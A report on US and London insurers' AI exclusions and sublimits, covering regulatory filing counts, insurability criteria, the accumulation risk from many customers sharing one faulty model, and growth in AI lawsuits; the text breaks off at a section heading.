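Most insurers' exposure to AI agents still comes from policies that were not designed for autonomous systems, according to an industry report cited in *What the Gemini and Claude hacking incidents mean for cyber insurers* (Recamara, 2026). Insurers can respond by changing the policy wording or by asking customers more questions. *When AI goes off-script*, by the British law firm Browne Jacobson, suggests that insurers ask whether a named person is accountable for each autonomous system and what the company has forbidden its agents to do.

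### Lower limits for AI losses

An insurer can also cover a risk but cap the payout with a sublimit, a lower maximum for one kind of loss. According to Life Insurance International's summary of an April 2026 *Financial Times* report, QBE had introduced a sublimit for "LLMjacking", in which criminals break into a company's language models and use them at its expense. A policy with a total limit of $5 million would pay at most about $250,000 for such losses. Beazley had drafted a sublimit for regulatory breaches linked to AI, but said the wording was still in development and not in any active policy.

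The report put both insurers' caps at roughly 10% of the policy's value, but $250,000 is 5% of $5 million. The 10% figure may be approximate or may refer to other versions of the wording.

QBE said it was adding protection for new risks, not narrowing its core cover. Assured (2026), a British cyber insurance broker, agreed, arguing that most cyber policies had not expressly covered LLMjacking before. It also knew of no cyber claim that an insurer had denied because AI was involved. Brokers and lawyers who spoke to the *Financial Times* worried that insurers would later extend the caps to other AI risks.

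Whether a sublimit adds cover or removes it depends on what the policy would have paid without it. Suppose criminals steal a company's credentials and run up a $1 million computing bill, and the policy has a $250,000 sublimit for such losses. The company gains $250,000 if the old policy would have paid nothing, but loses $750,000 if it would have covered the theft in full as an ordinary intrusion. Ropes & Gray think a cyber policy may well cover the break-in itself, because it resembles a conventional one, but is less likely to cover harm from what the criminals do with the model afterwards. Assured's view is therefore plausible for those later losses, but weaker for the break-in.

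### Employment, crime and umbrella policies

Fenwick reports that absolute AI exclusions have appeared in employment practices insurance as well as in D&O and fiduciary policies. Maschke and colleagues, who are cybersecurity consultants, add crime insurance, which covers theft and fraud against the business. Neither source names an insurer or reproduces a form for these policies, so the evidence is weaker than for Berkley's exclusion.

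The effect on employment claims could still be large. Maschke and colleagues give the example of a discrimination lawsuit over an AI tool that screens résumés. An employer can face that claim without having built any AI or even chosen the tool for its AI features. Fenwick points out that which policy applies depends mainly on how the claimant frames the case. A rejected applicant's discrimination claim normally falls under employment practices insurance, but shareholders might sue the directors for failing to supervise the same tool. If only the D&O policy had an AI exclusion, the company would be insured against the applicant's claim but not the shareholders' claim.

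An umbrella policy that "follows form" adopts the terms of the policy beneath it. An AI exclusion in the lower policy then usually applies to the umbrella too, so one endorsement can remove both layers of cover. An umbrella can also contain its own exclusion, as in the earlier example of the contractor with the collapsed roof. PropertyCasualty360's *Umbrella and Excess Liability Challenges in the Era of Autonomous Tech* (2026) reports disputes over follow-form language in AI cases. Gaps in umbrella cover may matter more now because insurers are reducing the limits of primary policies for difficult risks, which leaves more of a large claim to the policies above.

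ISO has probably filed a generative AI exclusion for umbrella policies, but no published count shows how many of them carry it.

### The London market's debate

Gale (2025) observed in *AI definitions a challenge for liability insurers' exclusions* that liability insurers do not agree on whether to exclude all AI or only generative AI. Hopkins' slides show how much an exclusion's scope depends on its definition of AI. One definition, from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, is "a technology that is autonomous". In an exclusion, that might apply to an automatic lift but not to a chatbot that waits for instructions. Guidance for British judges refers to tasks that normally require human intelligence, which could include the work of an old-fashioned tax program. A Lloyd's Market Association study describes automated software whose outputs come from a statistical model of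 data, and many ordinary forecasting tools would meet that description.

Insurers designed professional indemnity (E&O) policies for human error, according to another of the association's reports, summarised by Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan of the law firm Slaughter and May. An underwriter may be willing to cover a solicitor who fails to notice that a language model invented a case, but will not cover a fault in the firm's own software, which the report regards as a matter for IT or cyber insurance. A cyber insurer, however, may object that nobody breached the firm's security. As firms let AI agents finish work without a person checking it, more mistakes could end up covered by neither policy.

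Repeated mistakes raise another problem. Many professional indemnity policies have an aggregation clause, which treats connected losses as one claim with one limit and one deductible (the amount the policyholder pays first). Suppose an accountancy firm's AI tool makes the same error for 40 clients, and its policy pays up to £1 million per claim above a £25,000 deductible, with no yearly maximum.

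| Loss per client | Insurer pays if it is one claim | Insurer pays if it is 40 claims |
|---|---|---|
| £100,000 | £1 million | £3 million |
| £20,000 | £775,000 | Nothing |

If the losses were large, the firm would argue that each client's claim is separate, and the insurer would argue that they are all one claim. If the losses were small, the firm would argue for one claim and the insurer for separate ones. The clause existed long before AI, but a human accountant is less likely to make an identical mistake 40 times before anyone notices. It's also not obvious whether the common cause is the tool, the decision to buy it, or each failure to check its work.

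Ropes & Gray found some willingness among Lloyd's insurers to cover software enhanced with AI, but insurers often refused to cover the risks of language models, which they consider too unpredictable to price. Hopkins suggested questions for professional firms' application forms, such as who checks the AI's output, what qualifications those people have, and whether clients have agreed to the use of their confidential data.

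## How widely have the exclusions been adopted?

By the end of July 2026, insurers had filed generative AI exclusions with regulators in 49 states, but by early December no one had published a count of the policies that contain one. The filings show that many large insurers want the option of excluding AI, but not how many businesses have lost cover.

### Timeline

- July 2025: ISO announced its general liability filing, with a proposed start date of January 1, 2026.
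- August 2025: Insurers began filing to use the forms, according to a review of state records that Rosanes reported.
- November 2025: The *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W.R. Berkley had asked US regulators to let them exclude AI risks, as The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* recounts.
- January 2026: The ISO forms took effect.
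- February 2026: New filings reached a monthly peak of 413.
- April 2026: The technology news site The Information reported that states had approved more than 80% of large insurers' requests to exclude AI.
- July 2026: Joe Lam of Verisk told Insurance Journal that he did not know how many insurers were adopting the forms.

### Which insurers have filed?

A filing is weak evidence that an insurer uses an exclusion. AIG told Illinois regulators that generative AI was a "wide-ranging technology" and that claims would probably increase. But it also said it had no current plans to use its exclusion, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

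At least six major insurers had filed their own exclusions by April 1, 2026, according to *Chubb Is Excluding the Risk Its Own CEO Says AI Will Solve*, from The Intelligence Council's insurance newsletter (2026). The newsletter names Berkley, AIG, Great American, Hamilton and Philadelphia Indemnity. The sixth is presumably Chubb.

Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers, three of the largest US commercial insurers, sought approval to exclude AI from general liability policies, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. Insuraviews, which tracks insurance filings, also names Liberty Mutual, CNA and AXA, according to Big "I"'s report on its webinar. CSIS also lists Tokio Marine and Fairfax Financial.

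| Insurer | What it filed | Has it used the exclusion? |
|---|---|---|
| AIG | Its own exclusion | Said it had no current plans to |
| W.R. Berkley | Its own absolute exclusion, for D&O, E&O and fiduciary policies | Not known |
| Hamilton | Its own generative AI exclusion | Yes, in E&O insurance since 2024 |
| Great American, Philadelphia Indemnity | Their own exclusions | Not known |
| Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers | General liability exclusions, in ISO's wording or their own | Not known |
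| Liberty Mutual, CNA, AXA | Generative AI exclusions, probably close to ISO's wording | Not known |
| Tokio Marine, Fairfax | AI exclusions of some kind | Not known |

It is often unclear whether an insurer adopted ISO's text or wrote something similar. Rosanes (2026), in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, lists Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG as having filed "the ISO forms or proprietary equivalents" by April. The difference matters to policyholders because an insurer's own exclusion can be much broader than ISO's, as Berkley's is. None of these accounts names an insurer that postponed or declined the ISO forms.

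Philadelphia Indemnity belongs to Tokio Marine, so the same filing could also appear under different names in a list of subsidiaries and a list of parent companies.

### What does the 80% approval figure measure?

The 80% figure comes from The Information's *Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb Win Approval to Drop AI Insurance Coverage*. CSIS describes it as the share of requests from subsidiaries of large insurers that state insurance commissioners had approved. It doesn't measure how many insurers use the exclusions or how many policies contain them. An insurer that asked ten states for permission and got it from eight would have an 80% approval rate even if it never added the exclusion to a policy.

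Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most requests, according to PYMNTS. They may have received more requests than other states, so this doesn't necessarily mean they are the most lenient.

Insuraviews found a much lower approval rate, just over 41%, in filings from January 1 to April 21, 2026, but regulators had rejected fewer than 1%. The rest were presumably still pending or came from states where insurers can use a form without formal approval. Regulators approved about 98% of the filings they had decided. The two approval rates are therefore compatible, especially since The Information looked only at large insurers.

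One Insuraviews presenter said regulators usually reject more filings when a new kind of exclusion appears. The presenter thought regulators were treating the AI exclusions as a standard way of managing risk, not as a restriction of coverage. A simpler explanation may be that many insurers were filing text close to ISO's, which ISO had already submitted to many of the same regulators.

Regulators rejected only a few forms, some because they were too broad and others because they defined generative AI poorly or not at all. Regulators also objected to wording that removed the duty to defend, which they often see as an overreach, and to wording that conflicted with new state AI laws. The presenters thought regulators might later demand more specific language.

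Some later accounts claim wider adoption than the evidence supports. In July, LaPorte (2026) wrote in *Who's left holding the risk when insurers drop AI liability coverage?* that insurers "in all 50 states" had won approval to remove AI from standard liability policies. But the review of state filings that Rosanes reported in August found no generative AI exclusion in Minnesota.

### The Trades Coverage review

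That review is the most detailed public count so far. Trades Coverage searched state filings through July 31, 2026, and found 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions in 49 states and the District of Columbia. Of these, 2,369 were already in force. Rosanes doesn't explain the status of the other 1,709, which could include filings awaiting approval and forms with a later start date.

Trades Coverage used SERFF, the system through which insurers submit forms to most states, and Florida's separate I-File system. The filings in both are public, so other researchers could check the count. But Trades Coverage sells insurance to contractors, so it has a commercial interest in persuading them that their policies have gaps.

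Nearly all the records (3,955) concern types of insurance that contractors and small businesses commonly buy. These include CGL, umbrella, businessowners and E&O policies, so the total includes more than CGL exclusions. Insuraviews found that about 40% of the generative AI exclusions filed in early 2026 were for umbrella and excess policies. If the same share applied to the 2,369 records in force, about 950 would concern those policies.

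There are also far more records than insurers. An insurer that filed both CG 40 47 and CG 40 48 in all 50 jurisdictions would account for 100 records, so 41 such insurers would account for 4,100, slightly more than Trades Coverage found. A corporate group can account for more records than a single insurer if several of its subsidiaries file the same form.

In Insuraviews' data, seven insurers accounted for more than 60% of the generative AI filings in early 2026, and Liberty Mutual and AXA alone made almost 28%. The presenters thought this suggested "coordinated form development and ISO influence". But large groups that sell many kinds of insurance across the country would file a lot of forms even if each made its own decision.

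Filings peaked at 413 in February and then fell. One would expect a rush of filings around the start date and then a decline, because an insurer normally needs to file a form only once in each state, so the drop doesn't mean that insurers lost interest. Many insurers also file early in the year to prepare for major renewal periods. Of the more than 40,000 insurance forms of all kinds that Insuraviews examined through April 21, about 13,000 came in January.

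Insuraviews' larger totals include more than AI exclusions. About 15,000 of the forms it examined were exclusions, including ones for war, human trafficking and PFAS, the long-lasting chemicals used in non-stick and waterproof products.

### Counting insurers instead of filings

CSIS reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. This count is a better measure of how many companies are interested, since it includes each insurer once however many states it files in. It also fits the Trades Coverage total of 4,078 records reasonably well, since 60 insurers would average about 68 records each, or a little more than one form per jurisdiction. The comparison is rough because the Trades Coverage records go back to 2025 and the two counts may treat subsidiaries differently.

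The 60 insurers probably account for a large share of the market, because the companies that CSIS and Insuraviews name include some of the biggest sellers of commercial insurance. But the insurers may differ greatly in how they intend to use the exclusions. An insurer that adds CG 40 47 to every general liability policy would count the same as one that adds it only to the policies of a few software companies.

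Big "I" describes a filed form as a "back-pocket tool". Insurers often file a batch of exclusions together so the wording is ready if they need it, then apply each one only to customers they consider risky. They may also file a form before deciding what to do with it, because some states let an insurer use a form if the regulator doesn't reject it within a set time after filing.

The counts of insurers' own filings can also miss exclusions that are in use. An insurer that has authorised ISO to file on its behalf may be able to attach ISO forms such as CG 40 47 to thousands of policies without filing anything itself.

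Surplus lines insurers are a larger omission, because they generally don't have to file their forms. The Trades Coverage review covers only admitted insurers, and Rosanes notes that exclusions are probably more widespread when other insurers are included. For example, the review found no generative AI exclusions in mid-2025, although Hamilton had been using one since 2024, presumably in policies outside the records searched.

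### Is the exclusion on "thousands of CGL policies"?

According to the headline of Rosanes's September 2026 article in *Insurance Business*, the ISO exclusion was already on "thousands of CGL policies." The article's only relevant figure is the 2,369 records in force from the Trades Coverage review. Those are records of forms that insurers may use, not of policies. Some are for insurance other than CGL, and some may contain an insurer's own wording instead of ISO's.

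The headline could still be true, because one record might correspond to no policies or to 20,000. For example, a large insurer could have added CG 40 47 to all its small-business renewals in Texas, putting the exclusion on thousands of policies while adding only one record to the count. It is also possible that all 2,369 records are in force but affect very few policies. Millions of US businesses buy liability insurance, so a few thousand policies would be a very small share of the market.

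Verisk wrote the forms, but in July Lam could not tell Insurance Journal how many insurers were adopting them or how many policies included them. He had been discussing the exclusions with more clients, but said any new endorsement attracts a high degree of interest.

The wide use of ISO wording makes the AI exclusion easy to adopt but doesn't make adoption likely, because insurers can choose from many other optional ISO endorsements and leave most of them off any given policy. Cohen Seglias makes the common argument that insurers are likely to adopt the exclusion quickly because so many policies already use ISO wording.

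### Evidence from actual policies

Some businesses have AI exclusions in their policies. Known examples include the "by the insured" exclusion that Haynes Boone quoted and the broad ones brokers described to Insurance Insider US. But these mainly involve E&O insurance and insurers' own wording, not ISO's general liability forms.

People in the industry give different impressions of how common the exclusions are. In April, John Farley of the broker Gallagher said that "a few carriers" were starting to adopt the ISO exclusions and that the market was "just at the very beginning" (Lerner, *Insurers, brokers adjust as AI exclusions emerge*, *Business Insurance*). Greg Eskins of Marsh, another large broker, told Lerner that insurers had held back from drastic changes in either direction. Kara Higginbotham, who leads professional liability and cyber insurance at Zurich North America, thought that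 in most cases insurers didn't need to amend their policies for AI.

In *Protecting Your Organization from AI Insurance Exclusions*, Jeziorski (2026) wrote in August that insurers were "rapidly introducing sweeping AI exclusions" when customers renewed their cyber, E&O and general liability policies. The market may have changed over the previous four months, but Jeziorski gives no figures for the renewals. The account also fits poorly with the evidence that most cyber insurers have kept covering AI.

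In December, Lyons still described insurers as "starting" to address AI explicitly in their policies. That is closer to Farley's account than to Jeziorski's, although some insurers may have adopted exclusions quickly.

Customers may slow adoption. Alana McMullin, the insurance lawyer, told Insurance Journal that what policyholders buy and negotiate at renewal could influence how many insurers use the exclusions. A large manufacturer might threaten to move its whole insurance programme if its insurer insists on CG 40 47, while a small roofing company has less leverage and may not notice the exclusion. Exclusions may become more common among small firms than among large ones, though there are no published data on this.

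McMullin nonetheless expected insurers to quickly adopt some version of an AI exclusion in most types of insurance, judging by how they had reacted to earlier risks. CSIS thought the next round of renewals could be the first in which AI exclusions are the norm. The Insuraviews presenters expected umbrella and excess insurers to move first and primary insurers to follow. All three predictions rest largely on the filings.

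### Why the effect may take time to appear

Most business policies last a year, and insurers generally add new exclusions at renewal. Suppose a florist's policy renews every March, and the state approves the insurer's AI exclusion in May 2026. The florist would normally keep its existing cover until March 2027. The 1,709 records that were not yet in force at the end of July could take even longer to affect customers.

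Rosanes advises brokers that any policy renewed since August 2025 may contain an ISO form or an insurer's equivalent. The ISO forms probably did not appear in policies before January 2026, their proposed effective date. An insurer's own exclusion could have appeared earlier, as Hamilton's did.

By January 2027, nearly every one-year policy will have come up for renewal since the ISO forms took effect. Large brokers handle enough of those renewals to count how many included CG 40 47 or CG 40 48, and for which kinds of business. They would need to count separately the renewals where the insurer already had permission to use the exclusion. Otherwise, a low figure for 2026 might reflect slow approvals rather than insurers choosing to keep covering AI.

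## Why are insurers excluding AI?

Insurers want AI exclusions mainly because they can't predict how large AI losses will be, and because one faulty model could cause losses for thousands of their customers at once. The insurance broker Marsh opposes broad exclusions, partly because businesses have made very few AI claims so far.

### How insurers price a risk

An insurer prices a policy by estimating how often customers will claim (the frequency) and how much the average claim will cost (the severity). Multiplying the two gives the expected loss. If 2% of restaurants face an injury claim each year and the average claim costs $30,000, the expected loss is $600 per restaurant. After adding its expenses, a profit and a margin for error, the insurer might charge $900.

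Insurers have little data for estimating how often generative AI will lead to claims or how much those claims will cost, whereas they have decades of claims from accidents such as slips on wet floors. The frequency depends on what a business uses the AI for and who checks the output, and insurers often know neither. CSIS quotes a 2025 Lloyd's Market Association survey of 144 market participants, who answered mostly from opinion because insurers collected little data on their customers' use of AI. Models also change every few months, so a claim rate from 2024 may be based on software that few businesses still use.

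The severity of AI losses is also hard to estimate. To show how much they vary, CSIS lists Air Canada's chatbot case (C$812), the deepfake fraud at Arup ($25 million), a defamation claim against Google ($110 million) and Anthropic's copyright settlement ($1.5 billion). CSIS is wrong to attribute all four to a system confidently generating false content, since criminals made the Arup deepfake on purpose and the Anthropic case was about copyright. The $110 million is also the amount claimed, not an amount paid. The average AI claim on a restaurant's CGL policy may be ordinary in size, but there have been too few claims to know.

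Competition limits how much extra an insurer can charge for uncertainty. If the expected AI loss could be anywhere from $20 to $2,000 per restaurant, a cautious insurer would charge near the top of that range, and most restaurants would buy elsewhere. If the insurer excludes AI losses, it doesn't need to estimate them.

### The Berliner criteria

In 1982 Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, set out nine criteria for judging whether private insurers can cover a risk. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), written for the Geneva Association, a group of insurance chief executives, applies them to generative AI. In the table, "fails" means that generative AI violates the criterion under traditional insurance models.

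| Criterion | What insurers need | Problem with generative AI | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses happen by chance | Without systematic testing, it is hard to tell whether failures are random | Some challenges (probably) |
| Maximum possible loss | The insurer could afford the worst case | Faulty code or a long-running error could disrupt many businesses | Fails |
| Average loss | A typical loss is moderate | Fines and damaged reputations can make incidents expensive | Fails |
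| Loss frequency | There are enough similar losses to estimate a rate | Data are scarce and uses vary, but this should improve in the medium term | Minimal challenges (probably) |
| Information asymmetry | The customer doesn't know much more about the risk than the insurer | Insurers struggle to check a customer's AI and safeguards | Fails |
| Adequate premiums | The price covers losses and customers can afford it | Uncertainty raises the price, especially for small firms | Some challenges |
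| Coverage limits | The maximum payout is high enough to be useful | Insurers may hesitate to offer high limits | Some challenges |
| Public policy | The cover is acceptable to society | AI can produce harmful or biased content | Some challenges |
| Legal permissibility | The cover complies with clear laws | Copyright, liability and AI laws are still changing | Some challenges |

CSIS describes these ratings inconsistently. In its executive summary, it says that generative AI fails three criteria and is under strain on five more, but in its list of key judgments it says six more and names loss frequency as a failure. The correct number is five. In its detailed discussion, CSIS gives one criterion a green rating, probably loss frequency, because Jia and colleagues expect AI losses to become frequent enough to estimate. They name maximum possible loss, average loss and information asymmetry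 as the worst problems.

Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings are subjective. The ratings also cover generative AI as a whole, so a hospital's diagnostic assistant and a florist's advertising tool get the same ratings. Policy limits also solve part of the problem, since even a $50 million verdict costs a CGL insurer no more than the limit plus the legal defence.

Jia and colleagues recommend that insurers try out limited cover for generative AI now instead of waiting for perfect data. They also consider traditional AI, which predicts or classifies, relatively insurable. That fits ISO's decision to exclude only generative AI, and it weakens the case for Berkley's exclusion, which applies to nearly all AI.

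Information asymmetry causes two problems in insurance. One is moral hazard, in which a business may check its chatbot's answers less carefully because an insurer will pay for the mistakes. The other is adverse selection, in which the riskiest customers are the most eager to buy. Suppose half of an insurer's customers check their chatbots' answers and have an expected loss of $500 a year, while the other half don't and have an expected loss of $1,500. The insurer can't tell them apart, so it charges everyone $1,000 plus expenses. Some of the careful businesses leave because the price is more than twice their expected loss. The average loss among the remaining customers rises, so the insurer raises the price, and more of the careful businesses leave.

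In the Geneva Association's survey of 600 people involved in corporate insurance decisions, demand for AI cover was higher among businesses that used generative AI often or had already suffered a severe failure.

Adverse selection should matter less for commercial general liability (CGL) insurance, because most businesses buy it whether or not they use AI. But if most insurers exclude AI, one that still covers it could attract the customers with the riskiest systems. Each insurer then has a reason to exclude AI too, even if it would be willing to cover AI if the others did.

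### What happens if 1,000 customers use the same faulty model?

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 restaurants that use chatbots, and each restaurant has a 1% chance per year of an allergy claim costing $100,000. The expected cost is 1,000 × 1% × $100,000, or $1 million a year.

If the restaurants' claims are independent, the insurer can expect about ten a year. In 99 years out of 100 it will have no more than 18, which would cost $1.8 million.

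Now suppose all the restaurants use the same model. Each year there is a 1% chance that a faulty update makes the model ignore allergen lists and a customer falls ill at every restaurant. The expected cost is still $1 million a year (1% × $100 million), but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $100 million in a year when this happens. If it collects $1.3 million a year in premiums, that payout equals about 77 years of premiums.

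A more realistic case combines the two. Each restaurant has a 0.9% chance of a claim of its own, and there is a 0.1% chance of a fault that affects all of them.

| Cause of the claims | Expected cost per year | Bad year, about 1 in 100 | Very bad year, about 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent mistakes | $1 million | $1.8 million | $2.1 million |
| One shared fault | $1 million | $100 million | $100 million |
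| Mostly independent, with a rare shared fault | $1 million | $1.7 million | $100 million |

In the mixed case, the insurer could have 20 years of claims that look almost exactly like independent mistakes and still face a $100 million loss the following year.

Selling more policies makes an insurer's yearly claims total more predictable when claims are independent, which is the basic reason insurance works. It doesn't help when the same fault affects every customer, because the loss grows with the number of policies. A fault that would cost $100 million across 1,000 restaurants would cost $1 billion across 10,000.

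Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that insurers could not afford an AI provider's mistake that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses", CSIS reports. CSIS compares the danger to the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, in which conventional software failed at many companies at once. Storms and earthquakes also cause many claims at once, but an insurer can limit those by spreading its customers over a wide area. AI failures have no geographic boundary, according to a white paper from the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re. Existing approaches struggle to model these failures, Bolivar writes in *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*.

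The danger is probably smaller for CGL policies than for cyber or E&O insurance. Businesses give the same model different instructions and jobs, and most bad answers don't injure anyone. An outage like CrowdStrike's mainly costs companies income, which a CGL policy doesn't cover. In the restaurant example, a fault would have to make people ill at 1,000 restaurants before anyone switched the chatbots off.

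Accumulation also doesn't explain why the exclusions are so broad. An insurer worried about failures that hit many policyholders at once could exclude only those failures, an approach parts of the cyber insurance industry have discussed. But CG 40 47 removes cover even for an isolated mistake by one restaurant's chatbot.

### How fast are AI lawsuits growing?

Supporters of exclusions often point to the growth in lawsuits. The most quoted figure comes from *Smart Systems, Blind Spots*, a Gallagher Re white paper by Hill and Pocock, written with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Testudo. It found that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew 978% from 2021 to 2025, and 137% from 2024 to 2025, according to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026).

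The 978% increase started from a small number of lawsuits. The white paper counts just over 700 from 2020 to 2025. *Gallagher Re* (2026), a summary on the website Captive.com, describes the 978% as growth in filings. If that means filings per year, the total implies roughly 30 to 35 lawsuits in 2021 and 350 in 2025. CSIS describes it as growth in the cumulative total, which would imply about 65 lawsuits by the end of 2021 and around 400 new ones in 2025. Either way, a few hundred lawsuits were filed in 2025, in a country with millions of businesses.

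The data belong to Testudo, which began selling AI liability insurance in January 2026, and Gallagher Re makes money by arranging reinsurance. Both benefit if businesses and insurers worry about AI lawsuits. Their count may still be accurate, but the data are proprietary, so outsiders can't easily check which cases it includes. The definition of a generative AI lawsuit must be fairly broad, since the count includes dozens from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

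Other counts also show rapid growth but give very different totals. AI Law Wiki's *AI Litigation Trends Report 2026* (2026), citing an analysis of federal district courts, lists 22 AI cases in 2024 and 94 in 2025. Wolfe Research estimated about 800 consumer AI lawsuits against US businesses in 2025, according to CSIS. The consulting firm J.S. Held's *Copyright Cases Dominate as Regulatory and Product Liability Challenges Emerge* (2026) lists 42 new AI lawsuits in the second quarter of 2026, 35% more than in the previous quarter.

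The pace has also been uneven. Testudo's data showed a year-on-year increase of only 23% in the first quarter of 2025, according to Insurance Edge's *US News* (2025), so most of that year's growth must have come later. A forecast made in April 2025 would have greatly underestimated the year's growth, and assuming 137% growth every year could lead to a large overestimate.

To set a price, an insurer needs the number of lawsuits per business that uses AI, not the total. In McKinsey surveys cited by Jia and colleagues, the share of organisations using generative AI rose from 33% in 2023 to 71% in 2025. Judging by Testudo's growth rates, lawsuits nearly quadrupled over the same period, so they seem to have grown faster than the number of users. But the typical user probably also relied on AI for many more tasks by 2025, so the risk per task may not have increased.

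### Which of these lawsuits would a CGL policy have covered?

Many AI lawsuits concern harms that a CGL policy never covered. The table gives the white paper's published shares where they exist. These three shares add up to only a third of the cases.

| Type of lawsuit | Share of cases | CGL cover without an AI exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Patent infringement | 11.9% | No |
| Copyright infringement | 11.2% | Only for infringement in the business's own advertisement, so not for training data |
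| Privacy violations and misuse of personal data | 10.2% | Possibly, if the business published private material |
| Discrimination, consumer protection, securities | Not given | Generally no |
| Defamation | Not given | Usually, under Coverage B |
| Death or bodily injury | Not given | Often, under Coverage A |

The white paper labels the privacy cases "personal injury", which could mislead readers into thinking that a tenth of the lawsuits involve physical injuries.

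The insurance lawyer Alana McMullin told Insurance Journal that most AI litigation so far had concerned intellectual property, privacy, discrimination, consumer protection and securities. Securities cases are becoming more common. Cornerstone Research counted 15 AI-related securities class actions in 2024 and 12 in the first half of 2025, many of them brought by investors who said a company had exaggerated its AI abilities (Insurance Journal, 2025). These securities cases are a concern for D&O insurers, but not for CGL insurers.

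Injury cases are the most relevant to CGL insurance. Testudo's chief executive told S&P Global that they are a major category, and pointed to lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT encouraged users to take their own lives. Those lawsuits are against OpenAI, whose risks differ greatly from those of a roofing company that uses ChatGPT to write advertisements, so an insurer could reasonably want an exclusion for a developer like OpenAI but not for the roofer.

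A CGL insurer may still have to pay some defence costs in the other cases. In many states, the insurer must defend the whole lawsuit if the policy might cover any part of it. If a competitor sues over a patent and adds a claim that an AI-written advertisement disparaged its products, the insurer could have to pay to defend both claims. CG 40 48 would normally remove the duty to defend such a lawsuit.

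CSIS cites a chart adapted from Aon as evidence that insurers are retreating from AI. The chart covers 14 AI risks across eight types of insurance and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. But Aon's analysis dates from 2023, two years before ISO announced its exclusions, and most of the gaps existed already because each type of policy covers only certain harms. The chart lists AI-related bodily injury and property damage as covered by CGL policies, and CG 40 47 removes that cover.

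### What do reinsurers want?

Insurers buy their own insurance, called reinsurance, to help pay for very large losses. Suppose the insurer of the 1,000 restaurants pays the first $5 million of any disaster and its reinsurer pays the next $95 million. If the reinsurer excludes AI at renewal while the restaurants' policies still cover it, the insurer would have to pay all of a $100 million AI loss itself. It would have a strong reason to add its own exclusion.

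There is little public evidence that reinsurers are demanding AI exclusions. CSIS writes that reinsurance contracts are starting to take account of AI but gives no example. These contracts are usually private, so reinsurers may be demanding exclusions without outsiders knowing.

Reinsurance brokers have been more open about their concerns. In February 2026, Lockton Re wrote that CGL insurers "do not currently model, underwrite, or price AI risks", according to CSIS. Gallagher Re has asked for better information rather than exclusions. It wants independent experts to test AI models under realistic and hostile conditions, and to repeat the tests when developers update the models. Without such tests, insurers may charge for their own uncertainty instead of the actual risk, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*. The Royal Gazette,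 a Bermuda newspaper, quoted a Gallagher Re executive asking whether insurers should price AI liability from past lawsuits or "plug into people's AI systems and stress-test them".

### Marsh's case against broad exclusions

On an earnings call in October 2026, Marsh's chief executive, John Doyle, said that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty", and that there had been "very limited claim activity to date" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Nick Studer, who heads Marsh's risk business, said that some AI risks develop from existing ones and that insurers could not "unbundle" AI from the other causes of a loss. Other AI risks expose gaps in existing insurance, which he saw as a chance to adapt it. He was not certain that any risk was unique to AI.

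If an employee had written the roofing company's false advertisement, the competitor's libel claim would have been an ordinary one, of the kind the insurer already allows for in its prices. If AI now writes the advertisements and makes such mistakes equally often, the insurer's expected loss hasn't changed, even though every libel claim now involves AI. An insurer that then adds CG 40 48 and keeps the premium the same is charging the same price for less cover. AI losses are unpriced only to the extent that they exceed the losses from the human mistakes they replace, or arrive all at once.

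Marsh has its own interest in the matter because it arranges insurance for businesses, and exclusions make those clients harder to protect. But it doesn't dismiss the insurers' main worry, since Doyle said Marsh wanted to "better understand how these risks aggregate".

Insurers can reply that once the claims arrive, it will be too late to charge for them. Under an occurrence policy, someone injured in 2026 might sue in 2028 and win damages in 2030, and the 2026 policy would have to pay. An insurer that waits until 2030 to see how AI claims turn out will have sold four more years of policies on the same terms, and it can't add an exclusion or a higher premium to any of them afterward. Ignoring the exposure could also add to insurers' worries about having set aside too little money for future claims, according to Insurance Insider's *Is the market headed towards a second silent cyber problem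 with AI?*.

This is a good reason not to treat the low number of claims as proof that AI is safe to insure. It is a weaker reason to exclude AI completely, since insurers can also limit their losses by charging more, capping payouts or asking how customers check their AI.

Insurance Insider reported in June 2026 that insurers were reluctant to exclude AI because the market was softening, which meant they had to compete harder for customers. Gallagher expected insurers to see how claims developed before introducing exclusions, which fits the practice of filing exclusion forms without using them yet.

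### What data would settle the disagreement?

Insurers would first need to record whether AI contributed to each claim and which model the business was using. They would also need to ask customers about their use of AI when selling the policy. Otherwise, an insurer might know that it had 50 AI claims but not whether 500 or 50,000 of its customers used AI.

The most useful comparison would be between similar businesses that use AI to different degrees, such as restaurants with and without chatbots. If both groups have about the same number and cost of claims, AI mistakes are mostly replacing human ones, as Marsh's argument implies, and existing premiums are roughly adequate. If the restaurants with chatbots have more claims or costlier ones, insurers have been charging too little to cover AI. The comparison would have to follow each year's policies for several years, because liability claims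 arrive late, and separate CGL claims from the patent and securities cases that dominate the lawsuit counts.

Claims data would be less useful for judging accumulation risk. If several restaurants using the same model had the same kind of accident within a few weeks, that would be a clear warning. But a lack of such clusters would prove little, because a fault that occurs once in 1,000 years will probably not appear in ten years of records. To estimate that risk, insurers would have to find out how many of their customers depend on each model and test how a serious error in that model would affect those customers.

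## How might courts read "arising out of" generative AI?

No US court is known to have ruled on an AI exclusion. When one does, the result will probably depend on the state. In some states, "arising out of" applies to any loss that would not have happened without the excluded thing, while others require a closer link. Courts have similarly disagreed for decades over the pollution exclusion.

### Litigation so far

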